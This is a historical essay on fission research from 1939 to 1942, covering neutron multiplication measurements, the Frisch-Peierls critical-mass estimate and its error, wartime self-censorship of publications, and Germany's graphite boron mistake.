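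In the summer of 1939, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard found a way to determine η without counting fissions. Their paper, *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (1939), describes a tank holding 540 litres of a ten per cent manganese sulphate solution. A neutron source made of 2.3 grams of radium and 250 grams of beryllium sat in the middle, surrounded by 52 cans, each 5 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres tall. The cans held about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in one run and were empty in the next.

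Manganese becomes radioactive when it absorbs a slow neutron, so the radioactivity of the solution is proportional to the number of slow neutrons in it. The three stirred the tank before taking a sample, which averaged the radioactivity over the whole volume, so they did not have to assume, as the Paris team had, that the neutrons spread out evenly in all directions. The solution was about ten per cent more radioactive with the uranium than without it.

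To find η they also needed to know how many slow neutrons the uranium absorbed. They mixed sand with manganese powder until it absorbed slow neutrons as strongly as the oxide did, and put the mixture into some of the cans in place of the oxide. The activity of the powder showed that uranium was absorbing, as slow neutrons, about 50 for every 100 that the source emitted. The balance for 100 source neutrons is then:

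| | Empty cans | Cans of uranium oxide |
|---|---|---|
| The source emits | 100 | 100 |
| The solution absorbs | 100 | 110 |
| The uranium absorbs as slow neutrons | 0 | 50 |
| The uranium must have released | 0 | 60 |

So uranium released 60 neutrons for the 50 it absorbed:

η = (10 + 50) ÷ 50 = 1.2

This assumes that uranium absorbs only slow neutrons. It also absorbs some faster ones through resonance capture, and fission had to make up for those as well. Allowing for this, the three raised their estimate to "perhaps 1.5". That is equivalent to adding 15 resonance captures to the table, since (10 + 50 + 15) ÷ 50 = 1.5. The modern figure of about 1.3 lies between their two estimates, so they probably allowed for too many resonance captures.

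They gave no formal margin of error for η, but they could be much more certain that it was above one than of its exact value. Without the allowance, η would have been 1.25 if the uranium had absorbed 40 slow neutrons instead of 50, and 1.17 if it had absorbed 60. It would have been one only if the solution's activity had not increased at all, and the measured increase was twice the one in Paris.

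Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017), in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*, credit the Paris team with having "demonstrated the possibility of a chain reaction". This is fair if it means that the team had removed a potentially fatal objection. But the Columbia tank was still far from a self-sustaining reaction. With the allowance for resonance capture, it absorbed 175 neutrons for every 100 from the source, and the other 75 came from fission. This multiplication of 1.75 equals 1/(1 − k), so k was about 0.43. Uranium was releasing more neutrons than it absorbed, but each generation was less than half the size of the one before because the solution absorbed most of them.

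Anderson and colleagues therefore concluded that a chain reaction could run if a system slowed neutrons without absorbing many of them, and if uranium then absorbed most of them. They did not say that anyone knew how to build such a system.

### Could ordinary water be the moderator?

Water was cheap, and its hydrogen slows neutrons better than anything else, but hydrogen also absorbs slow neutrons. The obvious remedy is to use less water, so that uranium absorbs a larger share. On modern cross sections, uranium absorbs about 25 per cent of the slow neutrons in a uniform mixture with 70 hydrogen atoms per uranium atom, and about 89 per cent in one with 3.

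With less hydrogen, however, a neutron collides with uranium more often while slowing down, so resonance capture removes more neutrons. As the water is reduced, k first rises, because hydrogen absorbs fewer slow neutrons, and later falls, because resonance capture increases. Anderson and colleagues tried to calculate whether k peaked above one, but reported that this was "at present quite uncertain" and that they needed better data on resonance capture.

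Szilard remembered being more confident than that. By his account, he and Fermi believed the tank experiment had shown that a chain reaction was possible in uranium and water, until the physicist George Placzek visited and explained that with less water, more neutrons would be lost in uranium. Szilard could not recall whether they had published the claim. They had not, so Placzek's visit, or their own second thoughts, must have come before they submitted the paper on 3 July.

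Later measurements in Paris support Placzek. Joliot-Curie's team, now joined by the physicist Francis Perrin, found that resonance capture took about 20 per cent of the neutrons in a mixture with 30 hydrogen atoms per uranium atom. With 3 hydrogen atoms per uranium atom and the modern η of 1.3, a uniform mixture can sustain a chain reaction only if resonance capture takes less than about 14 per cent. Resonance capture already exceeded that limit with ten times as much hydrogen, and it increases as the hydrogen is reduced. Even with Columbia's optimistic η of 1.5, the limit would have been only about 25 per cent.

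The same team filled a sphere 25 centimetres in radius with uranium oxide and water, with 3 hydrogen atoms to each uranium atom, and immersed it in a tank. They concluded that for each source neutron that caused a fission, the uranium released eight neutrons in all. One fission cannot release that many, so they inferred that the new neutrons were causing further fissions, some of which caused still more. If each fission releases 2.42 neutrons, eight neutrons mean about 3.3 fissions, and k was about 0.7, so the chain reaction died out after a few steps.

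Placzek recommended helium as the moderator, because it hardly absorbs neutrons. Fermi found the idea of using a gas comical, called it "Placzek's helium" from then on, and kept looking for a better arrangement of uranium and water. Szilard wasn't enthusiastic about helium either, but he took the criticism of water seriously, and by early July he was calculating what would happen with graphite.

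## Why did leading physicists still doubt a usable chain reaction after 1939?

By the summer of 1939 physicists knew that uranium releases more neutrons than it absorbs, but they still doubted that a pile of natural uranium would work or that anyone could make a bomb during the coming war. A pile might fail because uranium-238 would capture too many neutrons in any arrangement. A bomb seemed to need either tons of uranium or a large quantity of a rare isotope that nobody knew how to separate in bulk. British physicists largely answered the doubts about the bomb in 1940 and 1941, while the pile remained uncertain until 1942.

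### Bohr's argument for uranium-235

On 5 February 1939, over breakfast in Princeton, George Placzek told Niels Bohr that Bohr's theory of fission must be nonsense. An essay in the review Inference explains his objection. In Bohr's theory, a neutron first merges with a nucleus and gives it extra energy. The nucleus then either splits or captures the neutron, releasing the extra energy as radiation. Uranium captures far more neutrons at about 25 electronvolts than at neighbouring energies. If more neutrons merge with nuclei at that energy, fission should become more common too, but experimenters had seen no such increase.

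Bohr worked out the answer while walking to his office. John Wheeler, the American physicist developing the theory of fission with him, set out the reasoning in Frisch and Wheeler's article. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235. If that isotope caused the peak in capture, each of its nuclei would need a cross section 140 times the measured average, which is more than quantum theory allows for neutrons of that wavelength. Uranium-238 must therefore be doing the capturing. Neutrons at the peak do not split it, so slower neutrons, which bring less energy, cannot split it either. Yet slow neutrons do split uranium, so they must be splitting uranium-235.

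Bohr could also explain why the isotopes differ. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, and a nucleus releases more energy when an absorbed neutron pairs with an unpaired one. In modern figures, uranium-235 gains about 6.5 million electronvolts from absorbing a neutron, while uranium-238 gains only 4.8 million. To split uranium-238, a neutron must also bring roughly a million electronvolts of kinetic energy.

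Wheeler bet Placzek $18.36 against one cent that Bohr was right to attribute slow-neutron fission to uranium-235. He would have needed to be more than 99.9 per cent certain to expect a profit, but he chose the sum as a joke about the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Fermi guessed that uranium-238 was responsible, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The question stayed open for a year, until Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota separated tiny samples of the isotopes. By March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia had used them to show conclusively that slow neutrons split uranium-235, and Placzek sent Wheeler a money order for one cent. *Further Experiments on Fission of Separated Uranium Isotopes* (Nier, Booth and colleagues, 1940) followed up the result in April.

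Bohr's argument hardly affected the forecast for a pile, because the Columbia tank experiment had measured η on the natural mixture of isotopes. It affected the forecast for a bomb much more.

### Why a bomb seemed out of reach

Ordinary uranium metal cannot explode, however much of it there is. Many of the neutrons from fission are fast enough to split uranium-238, but collisions soon slow them to energies at which uranium-238 captures them instead. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940 treated this as established.

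A moderator makes the reaction too slow for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a neutron in a mixture of uranium and water takes about 10⁻⁵ seconds to slow down and another 10⁻⁴ seconds to hit a uranium nucleus. The number of neutrons would therefore take at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Once the mixture reached several thousand degrees, it would burst its container and expand enough within 10⁻⁴ seconds to stop the reaction. The explosion would be about as powerful as one from the same weight of ordinary explosive.

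The remaining option was uranium-235. On 16 April 1939 Bohr discussed a bomb with Placzek, Wheeler, Eugene Wigner and others in Princeton, and concluded that nobody could separate enough of the isotope. Badash and colleagues report him saying, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He did not doubt the physics, and at a meeting in Washington later that month he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He added that if a separation method proposed by Lars Onsager of Yale worked well, there might be enough uranium-235 to wreck New York.

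Bohr judged the scale of the effort well, since the American project eventually cost two billion dollars, but he was wrong to treat that scale as a reason the project would not happen. In April 1939 no war had yet pushed a country to make such an effort, and no one knew how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a mass a yard across, which would weigh about eight tons.

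Other estimates were also in tons. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, worked out how to calculate the critical mass for a reaction driven by fast neutrons. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that he put no numbers into his formulae because physicists knew the constants only roughly. He hesitated to draw attention to the subject, and published only after concluding that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. Francis Perrin had been making similar calculations in Paris. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), a dramatised history, Perrin wrote to Peierls about them in January 1940, and Peierls too thought in terms of tons.

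Physicists estimated that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium. Szilard wrote in March 1939 that a fast-neutron bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. The estimates were too optimistic, because even tons of natural uranium would not have exploded. But they made physicists think of any uranium bomb as enormous, and for about a year nobody seems to have worked out how much pure uranium-235 one would need.

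### Why a pile might not work

Physicists doubted that a pile would work because every known way of saving neutrons lost them somewhere else. Adding water to uranium, for example, reduced resonance capture, but the hydrogen in the water also absorbed neutrons. If k∞ was below one, a larger pile would not help. Frisch and Peierls considered it "fairly certain" that uranium and water could not sustain a chain reaction, and they were right for natural uranium and ordinary water.

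Carbon absorbs far fewer neutrons than hydrogen, but nobody had measured how many. In July 1939 Fermi did the calculation for a uniform mixture of carbon and uranium, and told Szilard that carbon's absorption would have to be extremely low for a chain reaction. Szilard took this as a sign that Fermi was not serious. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says Fermi must have known that separate lumps of uranium would do better than a uniform mixture, and had calculated the mixture only because it was easier. Even so, Fermi was right that they needed to measure carbon's absorption.

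The same evidence made Szilard more optimistic. Early in 1940 he read the Paris team's paper on a sphere of uranium oxide and water, in which k came to about 0.7. He concluded that water had come so close to working that graphite should succeed. Over lunch he asked Fermi what he thought of the paper, and Fermi replied, "Not much." Szilard then wrote his own paper on uranium and graphite and sent it to the *Physical Review* in February, asking the journal to delay publication.

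Szilard turned out to be right, but the Paris result was weak support for his confidence because it showed how water behaved and left graphite's absorption as uncertain as before. An experimenter could reduce that uncertainty with about $2,000 worth of graphite. Szilard had asked the Union Carbide and Carbon Company to lend him that much graphite in October 1939. Its director of research refused, saying that he was a gambling man himself but could not gamble with the stockholders' money.

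### What governments did with the same evidence

Much of the official activity of 1939 began with a letter in *Nature* on 22 April, which gave the Paris team's estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within a week it had prompted physicists to approach the authorities in Germany and Britain.

German officials acted fastest. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry had Abraham Esau, head of the national standards bureau, convene a conference on 29 April, where those present decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Esau also banned exports of uranium compounds. Separately, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. Kurt Diebner, an army expert on explosives and nuclear physics, took charge of that project and had set up a research office by the summer, although his superiors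 were sceptical. Badash and colleagues quote the judgement that only Germany had a military office devoted solely to nuclear fission when war broke out.

In June Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, openly discussed the possibility of an explosion in a review in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, which alarmed physicists in Britain, France and America. He calculated that a supercritical mass would use up all its uranium in less than 10⁻⁴ seconds, in "an exceedingly violent explosion". If he meant a reaction with slow neutrons, Frisch and Peierls's later calculation contradicts him, because the uranium would fly apart after only a small part of it had reacted. The article showed that German physicists were thinking about explosions, but not that they knew how to produce one.

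In Britain the letter in *Nature* impressed G. P. Thomson of Imperial College, London. He and Lawrence Bragg, Rutherford's successor at the Cavendish, thought the government should act. Thomson gave a source of power an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely, but felt that even a slim chance of an explosive called for investigation. On 26 April the minister for co-ordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The Belgian mining company had little in stock, but its president agreed to report any unusual interest in uranium.

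British interest then faded. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe that anyone could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann of Oxford usually disagreed with Tizard but agreed with him on this, and encouraged his friend Winston Churchill to tell the Secretary of State for Air. Both men were judging whether uranium could provide an explosive for the coming war, so their advice did not contradict Thomson's estimate of an even chance of producing power, but it gave the government little reason to spend money on uranium. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, wrote some more hopeful analyses that autumn, but the research nearly ended after war broke out in September.

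In America the physicists had to approach the government themselves. Fermi's briefing of the US Navy in March 1939 led the Navy to offer the Carnegie Institution $1,500 for research. The institution declined the money but agreed to do the work. That summer Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They asked Albert Einstein for help because he knew the queen of Belgium, and their plan developed into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. The letter mentioned power and bombs, and said that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. It requested an official contact for the physicists and help in finding private money, but no government grant.

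The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's approval, but Edward Teller brought up money by passing on a colleague's opinion that nobody could usefully spend more than $15,000 on the research. When an army officer, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed, Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with further experiments.

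Adamson replied that troops' morale, not new weapons, won wars. Wigner said that in that case the army might not need such a large budget. Adamson promised them the money. By Szilard's account, the $6,000 did not arrive until the spring of 1940, and from the end of June 1939 until that spring nobody in the United States did any experiments towards a chain reaction in natural uranium.

Doubts about the pile continued to delay American funding. In June 1940 Briggs called a group of physicists to Washington to discuss spending about half a million dollars, then told them he would dissolve the group at the end of the meeting. He explained that if the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate why the government had taken advice from people who were not long-standing American citizens. Columbia finally received a $40,000 contract that autumn, after the committee had come under Vannevar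 Bush, who was organising American military research.

Soviet physicists also responded to the Paris results. Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated in 1939 and 1940 that fast neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, nor could slow neutrons in natural uranium mixed with ordinary water. They suggested using heavy water or increasing the proportion of uranium-235. These conclusions were much the same as those of physicists in the West, but the war soon interrupted Soviet research.

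Governments' early responses depended less on the physics than on who approached which official and what that official feared. They were also a poor guide to which country would succeed. Germany had the first military office for fission research but later ruled out graphite because of a misleading measurement, while the American effort, which succeeded, started with $6,000.

### Frisch and Peierls calculate a critical mass

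Otto Frisch moved to Birmingham in the summer of 1939. He and Rudolf Peierls were officially enemy aliens, so they could not work on radar, but the authorities considered nuclear physics less sensitive. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. They wrote their answer in March as a memorandum to the British government.

They started with the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus, called the mean free path. If a cubic centimetre contains n nuclei and each has a cross section σ, the mean free path is

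L = 1 ÷ (n × σ)

Frisch and Peierls took the density of uranium metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre. They assumed a fission cross section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, or 10 barns, so the mean free path L was 2.6 centimetres. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, Peierls's theory gave a critical radius of 0.8 L, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about one kilogram for a bomb.

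The reaction would also be fast enough. Each neutron would cause another fission within a few billionths of a second, so the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of e every 4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds, about 25,000 times as fast as with slow neutrons. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a sphere of 4.7 kilograms would release about a tenth of its fission energy before it flew apart. They compared the explosion of a five-kilogram bomb to that of several thousand tons of dynamite.

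The small critical mass also answered Bohr's objection about separating the isotopes. Frisch and Peierls proposed to do this by thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope in a uranium gas collects near a hot surface. They estimated that 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, could produce 100 grams of 90 per cent uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing enough for a one-kilogram bomb would take ten days. Building a plant of this size would be a large undertaking, but it would not take a country's entire efforts.

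### An answer that relied on a mistake

Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos puts the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 at 46 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls's figure was too low by a factor of nearly 80. Most of the error came from the cross section for fast neutrons, which they took to be 10 barns but is about 1.2.

Nobody had measured this cross section on separated uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls argued on theoretical grounds that almost every collision with a uranium-235 nucleus would cause fission, which would leave almost no scattering and make the fission cross section equal to the total for all kinds of collision. An experimenter in Paris had measured that total for natural uranium at 10 to 11 barns, and Mark Chadwick suspects this was the source of their 10-barn figure. But most of the total was scattering, so Frisch and Peierls were counting neutrons that bounced off nuclei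 as if they had caused fission.

Better evidence was already in print. Bohr and Wheeler's 1939 paper on fission included a measurement by Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution, who found a fission cross section of 0.003 barns for natural uranium with neutrons of 0.6 million electronvolts, which are too slow to split much uranium-238. If uranium-235 accounted for all the fissions, its own cross section was about 0.4 barns. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but seem to have missed the measurement.

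With a cross section of 0.4 barns in place of 10, and everything else unchanged, their critical mass would have been about nine tons, because the critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross section and the mass depends on the cube of the radius. Even the correct 1.2 barns would have given about 350 kilograms. The true mass is smaller mainly because scattering keeps neutrons in the metal longer and because uranium is denser than they assumed. Omitting scattering made their estimate too high, which offset part of the error in the cross section.

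Historians of the memorandum disagree about how much this matters. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls both assumptions physically wrong and says that Frisch invented a cross section twenty times larger than the known one. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the value, though far too high, was not unreasonable at the time, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis "fundamentally sound". That last verdict is fair to the method, which was to use pure uranium-235, fast neutrons and the mean free path, but not to the figure of 600 grams. The memorandum would have been much less persuasive without a figure of that order.

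Frisch and Peierls told the government that the only uncertainty was the critical size, which depended on unconfirmed theory, and that measurements on a small amount of separated uranium would settle it. They were too confident, since nobody had yet separated uranium by their method. But even officials who doubted the 600-gram estimate could see that the measurement was worth making, especially since Frisch and Peierls also warned that Germany might be working on the same weapon.

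### How the MAUD Committee became convinced

The British government responded in the spring of 1940 by setting up a committee under Thomson, code-named MAUD. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the committee was to examine isotope separation, reactor design and the properties of uranium-235, so it studied reactors as well as the bomb.

James Chadwick, who joined the committee, noticed that the figure of 10 barns conflicted with Tuve's measurement of 0.4 barns. He concluded that 10 was much too high, but he suspected that 0.4 was too low, because a uranium nucleus presents an area of about 1.7 barns to a passing neutron. The modern value lies between 0.4 and 1.7 barns. In 1940 and 1941, Chadwick and Frisch measured the cross sections with the cyclotron at Liverpool.

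The committee's estimate of the critical mass rose to about ten kilograms, roughly sixteen times the figure in the memorandum. This did not revive the old objection, because an aircraft could still carry the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* adds that the committee expected a bomb in about two years. At 100 grams a day, ten kilograms would take a little over three months to produce, and the true critical mass would take fifteen months. The British could therefore still consider a bomb practical after a large correction to the estimate that had persuaded them.

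The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with more scepticism than belief. By July 1941 they considered a uranium bomb "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". This forecast covered the war as well as the physics, and it was less certain than the one James Chadwick gave two visiting American scientists that October, which put the chance of an explosive reaction at 99 per cent, but only if pure uranium-235 was available. Having a bomb before the war ended also depended on building the separation plant in time. An estimate of two years was too optimistic, as the first bomb was not ready until 1945.

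A US National Academy of Sciences report of 11 July disappointed Bush. A few days later, he and James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the British report. Bush ordered another review. According to an online history at OSTI, a US Department of Energy office, he told Arthur Compton to consider the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) report of 6 November warned that explosive fission might become the dominant factor in war within a few years. Compton's committee considered the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

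By then the pile also mattered to the bomb. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote to Szilard that a chain reaction in natural uranium would produce a new element that might also undergo fission. Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge reported that December that this element, later called plutonium, could provide an explosive with a smaller critical size than uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence argued for plutonium in America in 1941. Making it in quantity required a working pile, and in November 1941 nobody had yet built a pile with k∞ above 1.

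## What did secrecy hide from outside observers?

In 1939 physicists published nearly everything important they learned about fission. Szilard tried to stop publication that spring, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join him. From the summer of 1940, American physicists withheld most of their important fission findings. When the Chicago pile became critical, outsiders still could not have read that graphite absorbs few neutrons or that a pile would produce a new explosive.

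### The agreement of March 1939

The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt at secrecy from private papers and interviews. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, but said only that he might cable in a few weeks to propose withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Kowarski recalled that when no cable came, the Paris group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, so they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons in March.

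The Columbia physicists sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then met Fermi in Washington and urged him to hold the papers back. Fermi thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he accepted the majority's wish and had the journal delay publication.

Then they heard about the Paris paper, and Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot-Curie to change his mind about publishing, since Joliot-Curie was sharing his results with Columbia without seeing Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

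While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends recruited others. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the plan. Bohr doubted that anyone could make a devastating explosion with fission or could hide important results from military experts. He still cooperated, drafting a letter that asked his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though he apparently did not send it immediately.

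### Why Paris refused

Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. His group also had practical objections. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they would have trouble raising money for it if others published first. They did not believe that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew about chain reactions already.

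Joliot-Curie's group was partly misinformed. Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, so an agreement between the two laboratories would have been enough to keep the results secret for a while. The group also thought the secret was already out, because the news agency Science Service had announced on 24 February that the Carnegie physicists had seen neutrons from uranium. But these were delayed neutrons, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard cabled to explain this, Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish at once. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission.

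Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that this decision also rested on a mistake. He had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, about the Columbia results and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi found that Goldhaber knew about them and concluded that the news had spread.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous, because the Paris estimate prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to approach their governments. He probably overstates what secrecy could have achieved. Anyone who had read the March paper knew that fission releases neutrons and could try to count them. Hagiwara had done so in Kyoto by October, although he might not have tried so soon without the results from Paris and New York. The plan might have gained some months, and it would have hidden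 the Paris estimate, which was too high.

### How American physicists stopped publishing

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, Britain and France withheld their work on fission, but Americans went on publishing. Szilard raised the matter with Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The committee did nothing. At its meeting on 27 April 1940 an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

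Szilard had already withheld his February paper on uranium and graphite, partly as a bargaining tool. He let the White House know through Einstein that he would publish the paper unless the government wanted it stopped, and he meant to insist on some action in return for withholding it. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof.

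That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

On 27 May 1940, Louis Turner sent Leo Szilard a draft paper for the *Physical Review* on making what is now called plutonium-239 from uranium-238 (Turner, 1940, *Letter to Leo Szilard*). Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not yet exist. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

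Szilard could stop only the papers he knew about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Making neptunium was the first step in Turner's process, but McMillan and Abelson had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

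By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was arranging a more reliable system. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear the harmless ones and show the rest only to a few people working on fission. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit. With France collapsing, the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks, without an order from any government official, the censorship covered all American research on fission.

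Some papers stayed withheld for years. The *Physical Review* received *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, a letter describing plutonium, on 28 January 1941 but did not publish it until 1946 (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946). In the spring of 1946, Tate and two other physicists were still discussing when to release the withheld papers (APS News, 2024). The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign for self-censorship was Szilard's most important contribution, because civilian officials and later the Army built their own secrecy on it.

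| Result | When physicists had it | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | March 1939 |
| Uranium releases more neutrons than it absorbs | Summer 1939 | August 1939 |
| Slow neutrons split uranium-235 | By March 1940 | Spring 1940 |
| A bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235 | March 1940 | Secret throughout the war |
| Graphite absorbs few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Secret throughout the war |
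| A pile would make a new element that might undergo fission | May 1940 | Secret throughout the war |
| Plutonium exists | January 1941 | 1945 (the discovery letter in 1946) |
| A pile becomes critical | December 1942 | 1945 |

### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that publishing the Columbia figure might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The Nuclear Museum also attributes the choice of heavy water to a mistake. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this explanation using wartime German reports.

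Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the crucial measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They packed bricks of electrographite, the purest carbon that Siemens made in quantity, into a sphere surrounded by water. By comparing readings with and without a cadmium cover, they isolated the slow neutrons that entered from the water, and measured how their density fell towards the centre. This gave the diffusion length ℓ, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. The absorption cross section is then

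σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × σₛ × ℓ²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms per cubic centimetre and σₛ is the cross section for scattering. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), which implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen measured 36. Because the length is squared, this meant about three times the predicted absorption, or 9.2 millibarns.

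To check whether impurities were to blame, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. A disc of the ash absorbed 7 per cent of the slow neutrons that reached it, when it should have absorbed about 25 per cent if it contained all the extra absorbers. They attributed most of the absorption to carbon itself, at 7.5 ± 1 millibarns. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another German physicist, had calculated that a pile could not multiply neutrons if the figure exceeded 7.8 millibarns, so even perfectly pure carbon seemed to leave almost no margin.

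They had missed the boron, much of which had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. In the conditions of this experiment, one boron atom absorbs as many slow neutrons as about 200,000 carbon atoms. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, reported in April 1941 that the graphite contained boron, and by March 1942 he put it at six to eight atoms per million. Park and colleagues calculate that seven per million, with a trace of cadmium, would bring the graphite's absorption to 7.7 millibarns, of which carbon itself accounts for only 3.15. The rest of Bothe's 9.2 millibarns comes from an incorrect scattering cross section, which the Americans used too. Heisenberg later blamed air between the bricks, but even one per cent of air would have raised the absorption to nearly 18 millibarns.

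Secrecy within the German project made the mistake harder to correct. Army Ordnance circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Fermi had encountered the same puzzle in New York two weeks before Bothe. The ash of some American graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its measured boron content implied. Szilard, like Hanle, suspected that boron had evaporated, but a physicist at National Carbon, the company that had measured the boron, thought this unlikely.

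Columbia withheld a figure of 3.0 millibarns. It matched Heisenberg's prediction, so it would have given German physicists good reason to suspect the Siemens graphite. But the figure was close to the true value by luck, because Anderson and Fermi had used commercial graphite that contained boron and should have measured more than 5 millibarns. When the Chicago group repeated the measurement in 1942, it got 4.9.

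A figure of 3 millibarns did appear in print in Germany in 1942, also by accident. Kurt Diebner, who had run the Army's uranium research, included it in a table of neutron data and credited it to Bothe, although it was Heisenberg's theoretical value. Bothe's real result did not appear until 1944.

### Error or supply?

Park and colleagues argue that Germany gave up graphite for sound reasons. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and imports stopped in January 1940. The replacement cokes, many of them made from coal, were less pure. When Army Ordnance reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. It also had an alternative in heavy water. The Norwegian plant had raised its output from 20 litres to a ton a year, and the Army was preparing to expand that to four or five tons. Höcker had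 calculated that, for the same mass of uranium, heavy water would give ten times the neutron multiplication of carbon.

There is a persuasive case that the Siemens graphite was impractical and that Germany had no obvious source of anything better. A pile built with Siemens graphite would have had to be far larger than the one in Chicago. The argument from the shortage of coke for steelmaking is weaker, because the Chicago group ordered only about 250 tons of graphite, while Germany was short of tens of millions of tons of coal and oil. A pile needed graphite made from coke with very little boron, which Germany lacked.

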